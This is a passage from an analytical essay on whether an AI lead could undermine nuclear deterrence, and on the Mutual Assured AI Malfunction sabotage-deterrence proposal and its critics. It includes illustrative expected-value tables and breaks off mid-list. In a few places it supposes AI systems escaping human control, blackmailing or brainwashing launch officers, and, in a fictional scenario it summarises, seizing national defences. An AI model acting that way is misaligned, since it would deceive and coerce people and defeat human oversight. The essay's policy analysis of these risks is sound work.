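2. It must let the leader neutralise other countries' second-strike forces. Otherwise a nuclear power could still credibly threaten to retaliate.

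Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions only for the sake of argument, to criticise the case for racing on its own terms.

A lead in AI could let a state subdue its adversaries without overcoming nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this "subnuclear dominance", and uses "strategic monopoly" for a lead that overcomes nuclear deterrence as well. Subnuclear dominance might decide a war at sea or over an island, but it would not make it safe to invade a country that could destroy several of the invader's cities.

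### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd work at RAND, a research organisation that has studied nuclear strategy since the early Cold War. In February 2025 they published a paper on what AGI might mean for national security. Mitre (2025) took its argument to a Senate subcommittee on 25 March, in testimony with the same title, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The problems are:

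1. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" that gives a significant advantage to whoever has it first.
2. It might shift the global balance of power more broadly, by changing what armed forces and economies can do.
3. It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
4. AI systems might become actors in their own right, beyond human control.
5. The pursuit of AGI might itself make the world less stable.

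Only the first of these is close to the premise of a race for decisive advantage. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a system so good at finding holes in enemy networks that it allows "a splendid first cyber strike". Nuclear strategists use "splendid first strike" for an attack that destroys the enemy's whole arsenal. Mitre's version would only prevent the enemy from retaliating with a cyberattack. The enemy would still have its missiles, so his example could satisfy the first condition but not the second.

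Mitre claimed very little certainty. He introduced four of the problems with "might" and the fifth with "could", called the emergence of AGI "plausible", and gave no date or probability. In a video that accompanied the testimony, he advised the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to prepare for surprises, such as China getting ahead. That advice supports researching whether such a weapon is possible, which costs much less than racing to build one. He also warned that easing one of the problems could make another worse, according to NSI's summary (2025) of a briefing he gave that June. For example, a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first would worsen the fifth problem.

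### Can AI find every submarine and launcher?

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think that if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, it could make a state "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate". But they doubt that AI will undermine deterrence (80,000 Hours podcast, 2026).

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a detailed case on the other side. Govind Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. He lists six things that a country would have to do to disarm a nuclear rival, all at the same time:

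- stop the rival from launching its missiles as soon as it detects the attack
- find and destroy its submarines, within minutes
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its missile silos, which takes almost a direct hit on each
- shoot down whatever survives
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

Pimpale thinks these requirements have protected nuclear powers because they are too expensive to meet, not because they are physically impossible. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold.

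He would use large numbers of satellites to look for submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. In clear weather, lasers of certain frequencies can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. Today's drones are limited mainly because they operate poorly without human help, a research problem that AI could well solve.

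Physics limits what the sensors can detect. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so it can only show a submarine's effect on the surface, which is smaller when the submarine is slower or deeper. Laser light fades exponentially with depth. If an extra 50 metres of water cuts the returning signal to a tenth, an extra 100 metres cuts it to a hundredth. Better software can pick a fainter signal out of the noise, but it can't recover light that the sea has absorbed.

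Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines, but they also move. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) lists three requirements for targeting them: the attacker must track all of a country's launchers, do so reliably, and get the information soon enough to act on it. A launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could reach any point in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres during a 30-minute missile flight. Pimpale points out that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, which shrinks the area to about 140 square kilometres. AI can shorten the time it takes to read satellite images, and engineers might build warheads that change course on the way. But some delay will always remain, and the attacker has to hit every launcher despite it.

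Iskander Rehman argues in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, that better AI would also help the side that is hiding. He describes underwater drones that imitate the sounds and other traces of a missile submarine, and AI that inserts fake imagery into an enemy's satellite feeds. Both armies in Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys to make the other waste ammunition. Rehman expects AI to favour the finders at some times and the hiders at others, so a decisive lead in this contest may be brief. A defender with somewhat worse AI might still do well, because its decoys only have to create doubt that the attacker must then resolve.

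### Missile defence and the tenfold saving

An attacker with good missile defence would not have to destroy every enemy weapon. At present the defence costs more than the missiles it stops. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, and says that building interceptors would become rational if AI brought their price down to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold saving, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. This would be a large change in the attacker's favour, but a rival willing to match its spending could still keep up.

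Even a tenfold saving looks ambitious. Pimpale takes his evidence from the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which launch satellites. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and overheads such as finance and legal work another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of about two at one company and three at the other. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut the cost of making and launching the rockets by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale replies that a good deal of manufacturing expense is office work too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale says his forecast does not require any progress in robotics, but even if he is right about star trackers, that is far from enough to show that a whole missile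 defence system could be built for a tenth of the cost without it.

He suggests putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea that the American government studied in the 1980s and dropped because of the cost. The system would need that many partly because satellites in low orbits keep moving around the Earth, and most of them would be in the wrong place when the missiles took off.

A country facing such a shield could also stop relying on missiles. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, raises this possibility in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, so he suggests that a desperate government might smuggle in small nuclear weapons and hide them in cities. This would be extremely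 dangerous for everyone, but it would restore the threat of retaliation without better missiles.

### Could an attacker stop the order to fire?

An attacker might try to disable the systems that leaders use to launch nuclear weapons, instead of destroying the weapons themselves. AI research could make a big difference here, because AI is already good at finding flaws in software. The defender's simplest answer is to keep these systems off every outside network. Fearon admits he has no answer if an AI gets around this by brainwashing or blackmailing the officers in charge, but adds that nuclear weapons might not be among anyone's top five problems by then. Even Pimpale thinks outright hacking is unlikely, though he expects AI to help an attacker confuse or delay the warning of an incoming attack.

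According to the Modern War Institute essay, the American command system consists of more than 250 separate systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority down to lower levels if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. An attack on the command system of a country with arrangements like these might cause the retaliation it was supposed to prevent.

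### How sure would the attacker need to be?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple formula for the smallest prize that would tempt a purely calculating state to strike first:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V* is the value of the prize, I is the cost of the attempt, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy completely. When π is close to zero, no realistic prize is large enough to justify the attempt, so deterrence holds.

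To see what π might be, suppose the enemy has 500 nuclear weapons and the attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one, on the ground or in flight. Suppose also that the attacker would lose one-hundredth as much by making the attempt as it would from the retaliation. These numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of stopping each weapon | Weapons that get through, on average | Chance that none gets through (π) | Smallest tempting prize |
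|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% | About 150 times the damage |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% | Two-thirds of the damage |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% | 6% of the damage |

A change from 99 to 99.99 per cent turns a suicidal attack into a tempting one for a government that cares only about expected value. A 5 per cent chance of losing a city might still deter real leaders. The table also exaggerates the damage from an attack that narrowly fails, because it counts one surviving weapon as full retaliation. Still, it shows how much accuracy the attacker needs, and how much it matters whether the attacker's own estimate is right.

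The attacker would struggle to check that estimate. Fearon argues that a disarming strike happens once and can't be rehearsed, unlike air traffic control, which people can test and correct for years. AI could build better simulations, but they would depend on assumptions about the enemy's secret arrangements, and nobody would know whether those were right until the missiles were in the air. He also cites Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which makes the stronger claim that theoretical computer science shows no AI could solve the problem of combining all the sensor data for such a strike. But results of this kind often leave room for approximate solutions that work well in practice. The lack of information is the better argument, because better reasoning can't replace facts the attacker doesn't have.

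Fearon compares some discussion of AGI to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules during play. He argues that if AGI can do anything physics allows, no defence would work, but racing to build it would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He concludes that the first two of RAND's five problems are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks, and that the spread of dangerous weapons to individuals and small groups deserves more attention.

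*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the race to AGI and concludes that the threat of retaliation does not protect a state that waits. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the winner's AGI brings "absolute domination" in every domain. If the losing state kept even a few dozen usable warheads, the paper's own formula for nuclear war would apply again.

Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state which could disarm all other states at once would have a decisive strategic advantage. That advantage would be decisive militarily, but it would not necessarily let the state dominate the world. The condition is also demanding, because a state that could disarm China but not Russia would still be in a relationship of mutual deterrence with Russia.

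### Inventing a technology and adopting it

The first condition, a sudden jump, conflicts with how earlier technologies changed warfare. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe study general-purpose technologies, which spread into nearly every industry, using electricity as their main example. They argue that such technologies affect military power broadly, after long delays, and largely by making the rest of the economy more productive. The countries that gain most are those with the industry and skills to use the technology widely, which may not include its inventor. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spread this way, other states could probably keep up and the leading developer would not necessarily get a decisive advantage.

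Mitre also told the Senate that, historically, the ability to adopt a military technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. This is somewhat at odds with the wonder weapon he described, and he left both possibilities open.

Even when a technology is adopted slowly, countries that fall behind can suffer. In a paper on international security, OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its makers intended it for trade, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine, a malaria drug, later extended the reach of European armies. But none of the countries they attacked had nuclear weapons, and Europe's lead over them had lasted for generations.

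The main reply to Ding and Dafoe is that superintelligence could speed up its own adoption. People took decades to redesign factories for electric motors, whereas an AI engineer could itself do the redesign needed to adopt AI, write the manuals and train the staff. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Pimpale adds that an AI needs a security clearance only once, and a defence contractor can then run as many copies as it likes.

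This is a strong reply for desk work, but Fearon's objection concerns everything else. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and armed forces have to make thousands of small decisions before they can use a new weapon. The people making them disagree, keep information to themselves and protect their budgets. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to go from an idea to trained units, with five years of desk work and five of construction, testing and training. AI that did the desk work a hundred times faster would reduce the total to just over five years. A country would have to speed up the other half as well before its lead in AI produced a sudden jump in military power.

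### How long would the lead last?

As of 2026, the best Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more, according to the Brookings estimate cited earlier. One way to judge the value of that lead is by METR's measure of AI progress, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete on its own. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's finding that this length was doubling every seven months. In January 2026, METR reported that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

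If "several months" means six, the leader's models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's if task length doubles every seven months, and about four times as long if it doubles every 89 days. Task length is not a measure of military power, though either gap would matter in a software company. The follower would also have the leader's current capabilities six months later.

Building the hardware would take much longer than half a year. Pimpale expects the United States to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation in 2028, and he expects the danger to nuclear deterrence to come in the mid-2030s. A leader would therefore need a lead of several years, or factories that could build a constellation, a fleet of drones and a missile shield in months. An intelligence explosion might give the leader far better designs, but it might still be unable to build tens of thousands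 of interceptors before the rival caught up.

Comparisons of models also leave out the chance that spies steal the weights and the number of copies each country can run. Amodei cared so much about chips because they limit that number.

The defender could also see the hardware being deployed and respond. Pimpale concedes that a lagging country could build more silos, submarines and mobile launchers and keep them on higher alert, which would work in the short term. He thinks the country would eventually lose because each new silo would cost more to build than to defeat, an argument that depends on his tenfold saving.

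The leader might not know how large its lead was. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. According to the Modern War Institute essay, nobody will have an equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. Mitre and Predd call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. A government considering a nuclear first strike would have to be confident in its assessment of its rival's AI as well as its submarines.

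For these reasons, a lead like the present one seems unlikely to give a decisive military advantage over a major nuclear power. Such an advantage remains possible with a much longer lead, much faster manufacturing, or a method of attack that nobody has thought of, though the likelihood of the last is hard to estimate.

### Military writers take up the idea

The premise had reached professional military publications by early 2026. In February, Marine Corps University Press published Ben Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which he tells officers that AGI will be the "ultimate asymmetric weapon", surpassing even nuclear weapons. Zweibelson borrows Aschenbrenner's comparison of today's AI to the first atomic bombs and of AGI to the hydrogen bombs that followed seven years later. He writes that no one without AGI will be able to stop an evil user of it. He wants "the Free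 World" to win the race and avert the dangers that would remain for the winner, and he asks the military profession to advise policymakers accordingly.

Zweibelson sorts opinion on AI into three "tribes". "Boomers" think AI will stay an ordinary tool under human control, "doomers" expect it to enslave or destroy humanity, and "groomers" think nobody can stop AGI but that careful preparation could make it a blessing. Fearon would not fit comfortably into any of them, because he is willing to suppose that superintelligence arrives and doubts only that it would cancel nuclear deterrence.

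The article opens with a fictional history. OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027, partly by theft. By 2030 the American system has invented a defence that makes any incoming weapon harmless. The American system then takes control of the country's defences, and the Chinese system responds within 12 hours. The two systems destroy each other and most advanced technology, leaving humanity at a seventeenth-century level of technology.

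The story doesn't explain how the perfect defence works. It also contradicts the idea that a lead of months or a year is decisive. In it, the United States gets AGI first and is the only country to have it for about a year, but is no safer as a result. China catches up, both countries spend the next three years arming, and neither can tell who won.

Rehman, writing for a similar readership at West Point, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He expects advanced AI to speed up and distort nuclear deterrence but not end it, and he advises American officials to be careful about announcing that they want AI wonder weapons. Such announcements could intensify a nuclear competition with Russia and China that he thinks the United States may no longer have the money or factories to dominate.

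## Can the threat of sabotage deter a state from seeking AI dominance?

A government may try to stop a rival from gaining a lead in AI without being sure the lead would be decisive, if it finds the possibility frightening enough. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on that fear in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. They accepted that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner had used the same conquest to argue that the United States should build superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang concluded that other powers would not let any state gain sole control of it.

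The three came from both sides of the debate. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies and sells to the Pentagon.

They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They hoped this expectation would deter every government from trying.

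### Why success and failure would both alarm a rival

Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and China is not. If the Americans can control it, China may be at their mercy. If they can't, the AI may be as dangerous to China as to the United States. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to stop the project whatever they think of American safety research, and whether Amodei or Tegmark was right in their disagreement about whether people could keep control. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the country that is behind likewise gets almost nothing if the leader's AI does what the leader wants, and suffers the full harm of the disaster if it doesn't.

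The United States might also win the race and then use superintelligence peacefully. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that an American promise to do so would not reassure Russia. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests a design that might make such a promise binding. The United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without this safeguard. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such tight constraints.

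Both dangers would be greatest during fully autonomous AI research and development, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion". It could set off an intelligence explosion, and a small lead could then grow quickly while people supervised the work less than ever. To show that this concern is not merely theoretical, Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's hope for a durable advantage and Altman's remark about doing a decade's research in a year or a month, both of which Chinese and Russian analysts can also read.

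### From espionage to missiles

States could interfere with a rival's project in milder or harsher ways, which the three arranged as an escalation ladder:

1. espionage, to find out how far the project has got
2. covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them
4. physical attacks on data centres
5. wider hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI

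Starting with the mildest methods gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those methods work before trying anything worse.

Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions is more detailed and more alarming. After cyberattacks, it escalates to hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading AI researchers, launching missiles, and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Still, a government that believed its survival was at stake would have a reason to keep escalating if the earlier steps failed.

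Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's AI projects are easy targets. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat for developers to put them underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. A company could fix some of this, but the time and money it spent would slow it down in the race.

As precedents for sabotaging a rival's weapons programme, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. North Korea had them, and its programme continued despite the sabotage. None of these cases involved one great nuclear power attacking another's most valuable industry.

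The idea of bombing data centres also predated MAIM. In a 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on advanced AI, whose members would be willing to destroy a data centre that violated it. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the forum post that announced the new paper, thought the escalation ladder was not too different from this. But Yudkowsky wanted to enforce an agreement, while MAIM could start without one because each state would be acting to protect itself.

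### How could states keep the threat from becoming a war?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that MAIM would arise by default but that states would have to maintain it. They wanted governments to tell each other which projects would provoke them and how they would respond. They also wanted states to develop better cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles, and to build their data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Finally, they wanted states to allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a data centre without revealing its other secrets.

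One surprising recommendation is that states should not protect their data centres too well. This also has a precedent in the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences, partly so that neither would think it could survive a nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

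*Superintelligence Strategy* combines MAIM with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the US economy and armed forces, and making more chips in the United States in case it loses access to Taiwan's. Under this strategy, the United States can keep competing with China, and any state can be ahead in AI so long as it does not seek a monopoly.

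They therefore opposed the kind of Manhattan Project that the congressional commission had recommended four months earlier. They objected that its supporters assume rivals will accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of dying from somebody else's mistake, when those rivals could act to prevent either. In their view, the project would be too big to hide and would invite attack before it produced any advantage.

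The Harrises, in *America's Superintelligence Project*, wanted a fully secure data centre so that attacks would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja would see a problem with this, because they argue that a state that hardens its projects while refusing to be open about them or negotiate will give its rivals "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Security that would reassure an American official could convince a Chinese one that the United States was about to seek AI dominance.

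### When would sabotage pay?

A rival that weighed only expected gains and losses would sabotage a project if:

s × p × L > C + q × E

Here s is the chance that sabotage works, p is the chance that the project would otherwise give its owner dominance (0.2), and L is what the rival would lose if it did (100). C is the cost of the sabotage (2), q is the chance that it leads to war (0.1), and E is the loss from that war (80). The values in parentheses are illustrative, and the last two rows of the table each change one assumption.

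| Case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage works 90% of the time | 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18 | 2 + 0.1 × 80 = 10 | Yes |
| Sabotage works 40% of the time | 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8 | 10 | No |
| 40%, plus a 0.1 chance of an equally costly loss of control | 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12 | 10 | Yes |
| 90%, but the chance of war is 0.3 | 18 | 2 + 0.3 × 80 = 26 | No |

With the original numbers, sabotage is worthwhile only if it works more than half the time. Fear of an accident matters so much to the argument because it can make an attack worthwhile even when the attacker doubts that it will work, as the third row shows.

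Deterrence also requires the leading country to decide that seeking dominance isn't worthwhile. Suppose it values dominance at 100, has the same 0.2 chance of getting it, and would spend 5 on the project. Without sabotage, it expects to gain 20 − 5 = 15. If its rival will certainly attack and sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, it expects 2 − 5 = −3, even before counting the risk of war, so it stays out. If sabotage works only 40 per cent of the time, it expects 12 − 5 = 7 and goes ahead. It also knows that its rival would probably not attack in this case. Unreliable sabotage therefore weakens MAIM by making the rival less willing to attack and the leading country less afraid of an attack.

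Sabotage can also come too early or too late. Early on, the rival might put the chance of dominance at 0.05, so sabotage that works 90 per cent of the time has an expected gain of 4.5, less than the 10 needed to justify it. Once that chance reaches 0.5, the project's own AI might defend it so well that sabotage works 15 per cent of the time, for an expected gain of 7.5, which is still too low. The rival has to act between these two points, and it may not know when.

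*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. But it does in the simple case above. When sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, the leader stays out and the rival has nothing to attack. The critique's warning about miscalculation is stronger, because this result requires both governments to know the numbers. If the leader believes sabotage works 40 per cent of the time and its rival believes it works 90 per cent of the time, the leader will go ahead without expecting an attack, and the rival will attack.

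### How is MAIM different from nuclear deterrence?

The name invites a comparison that does not flatter MAIM.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites and radar can detect missiles on their way | Satellites can see a data centre, but not what the AI inside it can do |
| Red line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, or something vaguer |
| Retaliation | Weapons that survive the attack devastate the attacker | None needed, because rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds |
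| Timing | A state responds after an attack has begun | A state has to act on a forecast, while there is still peace |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including the ability to tell who attacked, weapons that survive a first strike, and confidence that the reply will get through. They judge that MAIM lacks or may lack all seven. Michael Mazarr of RAND goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM makes striking first the rule.

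Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they used the nuclear parallel to explain MAIM, and that MAIM does not depend on it. They argue that states don't need weapons that can survive a first strike if they don't plan to wait for one, and that a state can learn that such projects get sabotaged without knowing who sabotaged its own. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They also want it to last only some years, until states can move to a system with better verification.

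This is a good answer on retaliation and attribution, but it concedes Mazarr's main point. A nuclear power that keeps its submarines hidden can wait and see, and waiting is usually its safest option. Under MAIM, waiting may be fatal, so a nervous government has a reason to act early.

### Would a rival know when to act?

The most detailed account of this difficulty is *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI published the essay as Abecassis's own opinion. *Refining MAIM* tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence, including that the state making the threat can tell when someone has crossed the line.

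He thinks fully automated AI research is a bad place to draw the line. By then there may be very little time left, since the same systems might go from writing ordinary software to building a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. The line is also easy to approach in small steps, because each new model speeds up human researchers a bit more than the last, and no single step looks worth a war. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do or how much they will improve it after training, and a foreign intelligence service would know even less.

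Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what would get its aircraft shot down when they stray into NATO airspace, but it would presumably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

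These examples show that a vague threat can work, but a blackout across the United States would be obvious to everyone, and so is a fighter jet over Estonia. It is much harder to tell when AI research has become automated. The speed-up that Amodei reported in September 2026 is well short of fully autonomous recursion, but it is the sort of gradual change that worried Abecassis. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines would be too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" as an example.

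Inspections would help, and in the original paper, the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing the line unless inspections let it detect the crossing. It could threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but this would be blackmail, which states have good reasons to resist.

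His own solution is to draw the line much earlier, at factories for advanced chips or at large concentrations of chips in data centres. Satellites, customs records and power bills can reveal a good deal about both. But states would also have to give up some harmless and useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could accommodate earlier lines once states could check them, so the two sides are closer on this than the tone of the exchange suggests.

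Jason Ross Arnold made a similar objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but bad intelligence does more harm when governments have a doctrine of attacking based on it.

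A rival might also see everything and not be worried. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident that Chinese analysts will notice the danger. They add that spies and military hackers don't need much persuading, since their job is already to watch rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. That is a good reason to expect espionage and cyberattacks, the lower steps of the escalation ladder. But a missile strike on another country's data centres would require national leaders to act on a forecast about a machine that nobody has built.

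### Would sabotage stop a project or only slow it down?

Abecassis uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that an action will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the harm to it will outweigh the gain even if the action succeeds. For example, arming an ally to resist an invasion is denial, while threatening the invader with economic sanctions is punishment. MAIM is mainly a threat of denial, and such threats tend to be more stable than threats of punishment, provided the denial works.

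Abecassis doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter a state. Engineers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to the last good copy. Cyberweapons can destroy hardware, but Stuxnet, the program that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips sit in many buildings under different owners, who could turn off the power. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. They slowed each other down, but even unrestricted hacking and physical strikes never halted AI development, though he notes that the sample is small.

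Mazarr likewise says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory with missiles unless it used nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that an owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. Abecassis concludes that if sabotage only delays a project, the attacker will have to threaten broader punishment to compensate, which will raise the risk of war.

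Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if sabotage would not always stop a determined state. Developers might choose safer methods if they knew that a recursion was most likely to get them attacked. They would also have to divert money from research to protection, and everyone else could judge how determined they were from their reaction to the first mild attacks. Delaney suggests another cheap method. China could hide malicious code in an American model, or just claim that it had, and the Pentagon might then be afraid to use the model for anything important.

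How much a delay helps the attacker depends on what it fears. A country six months behind can erase the lead by setting its rival back six months, even though this doesn't stop superintelligence. Below Wildeford and Delaney's article, an anonymous commenter defending the paper counts even the theft of model weights as a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap. In the calculation above, s should therefore be the chance that sabotage prevents dominance, which may be much higher than the chance that it ends the project. But narrowing the gap does not address loss of control, and stealing the weights would leave two countries with a dangerous system instead of one.

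In an earlier criticism, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller wrote that halting its own AI development leaves a state about as badly off as suffering a MAIM attack, because both mean "loss of the program". On that reasoning, a state might as well carry on and see what happens. This overlooks the money a state would save by stopping early, the war it might avoid, and the restraint it could demand from its rival in return. But it does show why threats alone may not be enough, since a government is much more likely to give up a project if it gets something for doing so.

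### Who would dare to attack?

If China attacked an American data centre, the United States could hit back. Wildeford and Delaney note that in its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than retaliation. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation in advance, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory.

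Governments also regard training an AI model as normal and a missile strike on a civilian building as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as the danger becomes clearer, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but opinion has to change in the target country as well as in the attacking one, or the target will see the strike as unprovoked and respond accordingly.

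The RAND critics called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. Each side could in principle accept the same rule for itself, but MAIM's proponents have sometimes described it less even-handedly. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, presents MAIM as a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and calls for the United States to make clear that it will retaliate against rivals' destabilising projects. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that the Americans intend to stay ahead and attack anyone who tries to catch up.

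The RAND researchers feared that each country would watch the other's AI research "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race creates much of this danger and that MAIM would reduce it through gradual escalation and communication between governments. They acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, which can at least hope to catch up. Most of the debate is about the United States and China, but MAIM would have to satisfy every nuclear power that felt left behind.

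### A forecast, a recommendation, or both?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued both that states will behave this way and that they should take steps to make the arrangement last. Wildeford and Delaney criticised the paper for not clearly separating the prediction from the recommendation, and the commenter who defended it under their article agreed that it could have been clearer. The distinction matters because a government has to plan for MAIM if it is going to happen anyway, even if it disapproves. But it would be very strange for an American strategist to persuade China to threaten American data centres if China would not otherwise do so.

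In December 2025 Delaney put numbers on the forecast, treating the United States as the leader. He gave three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have come true:

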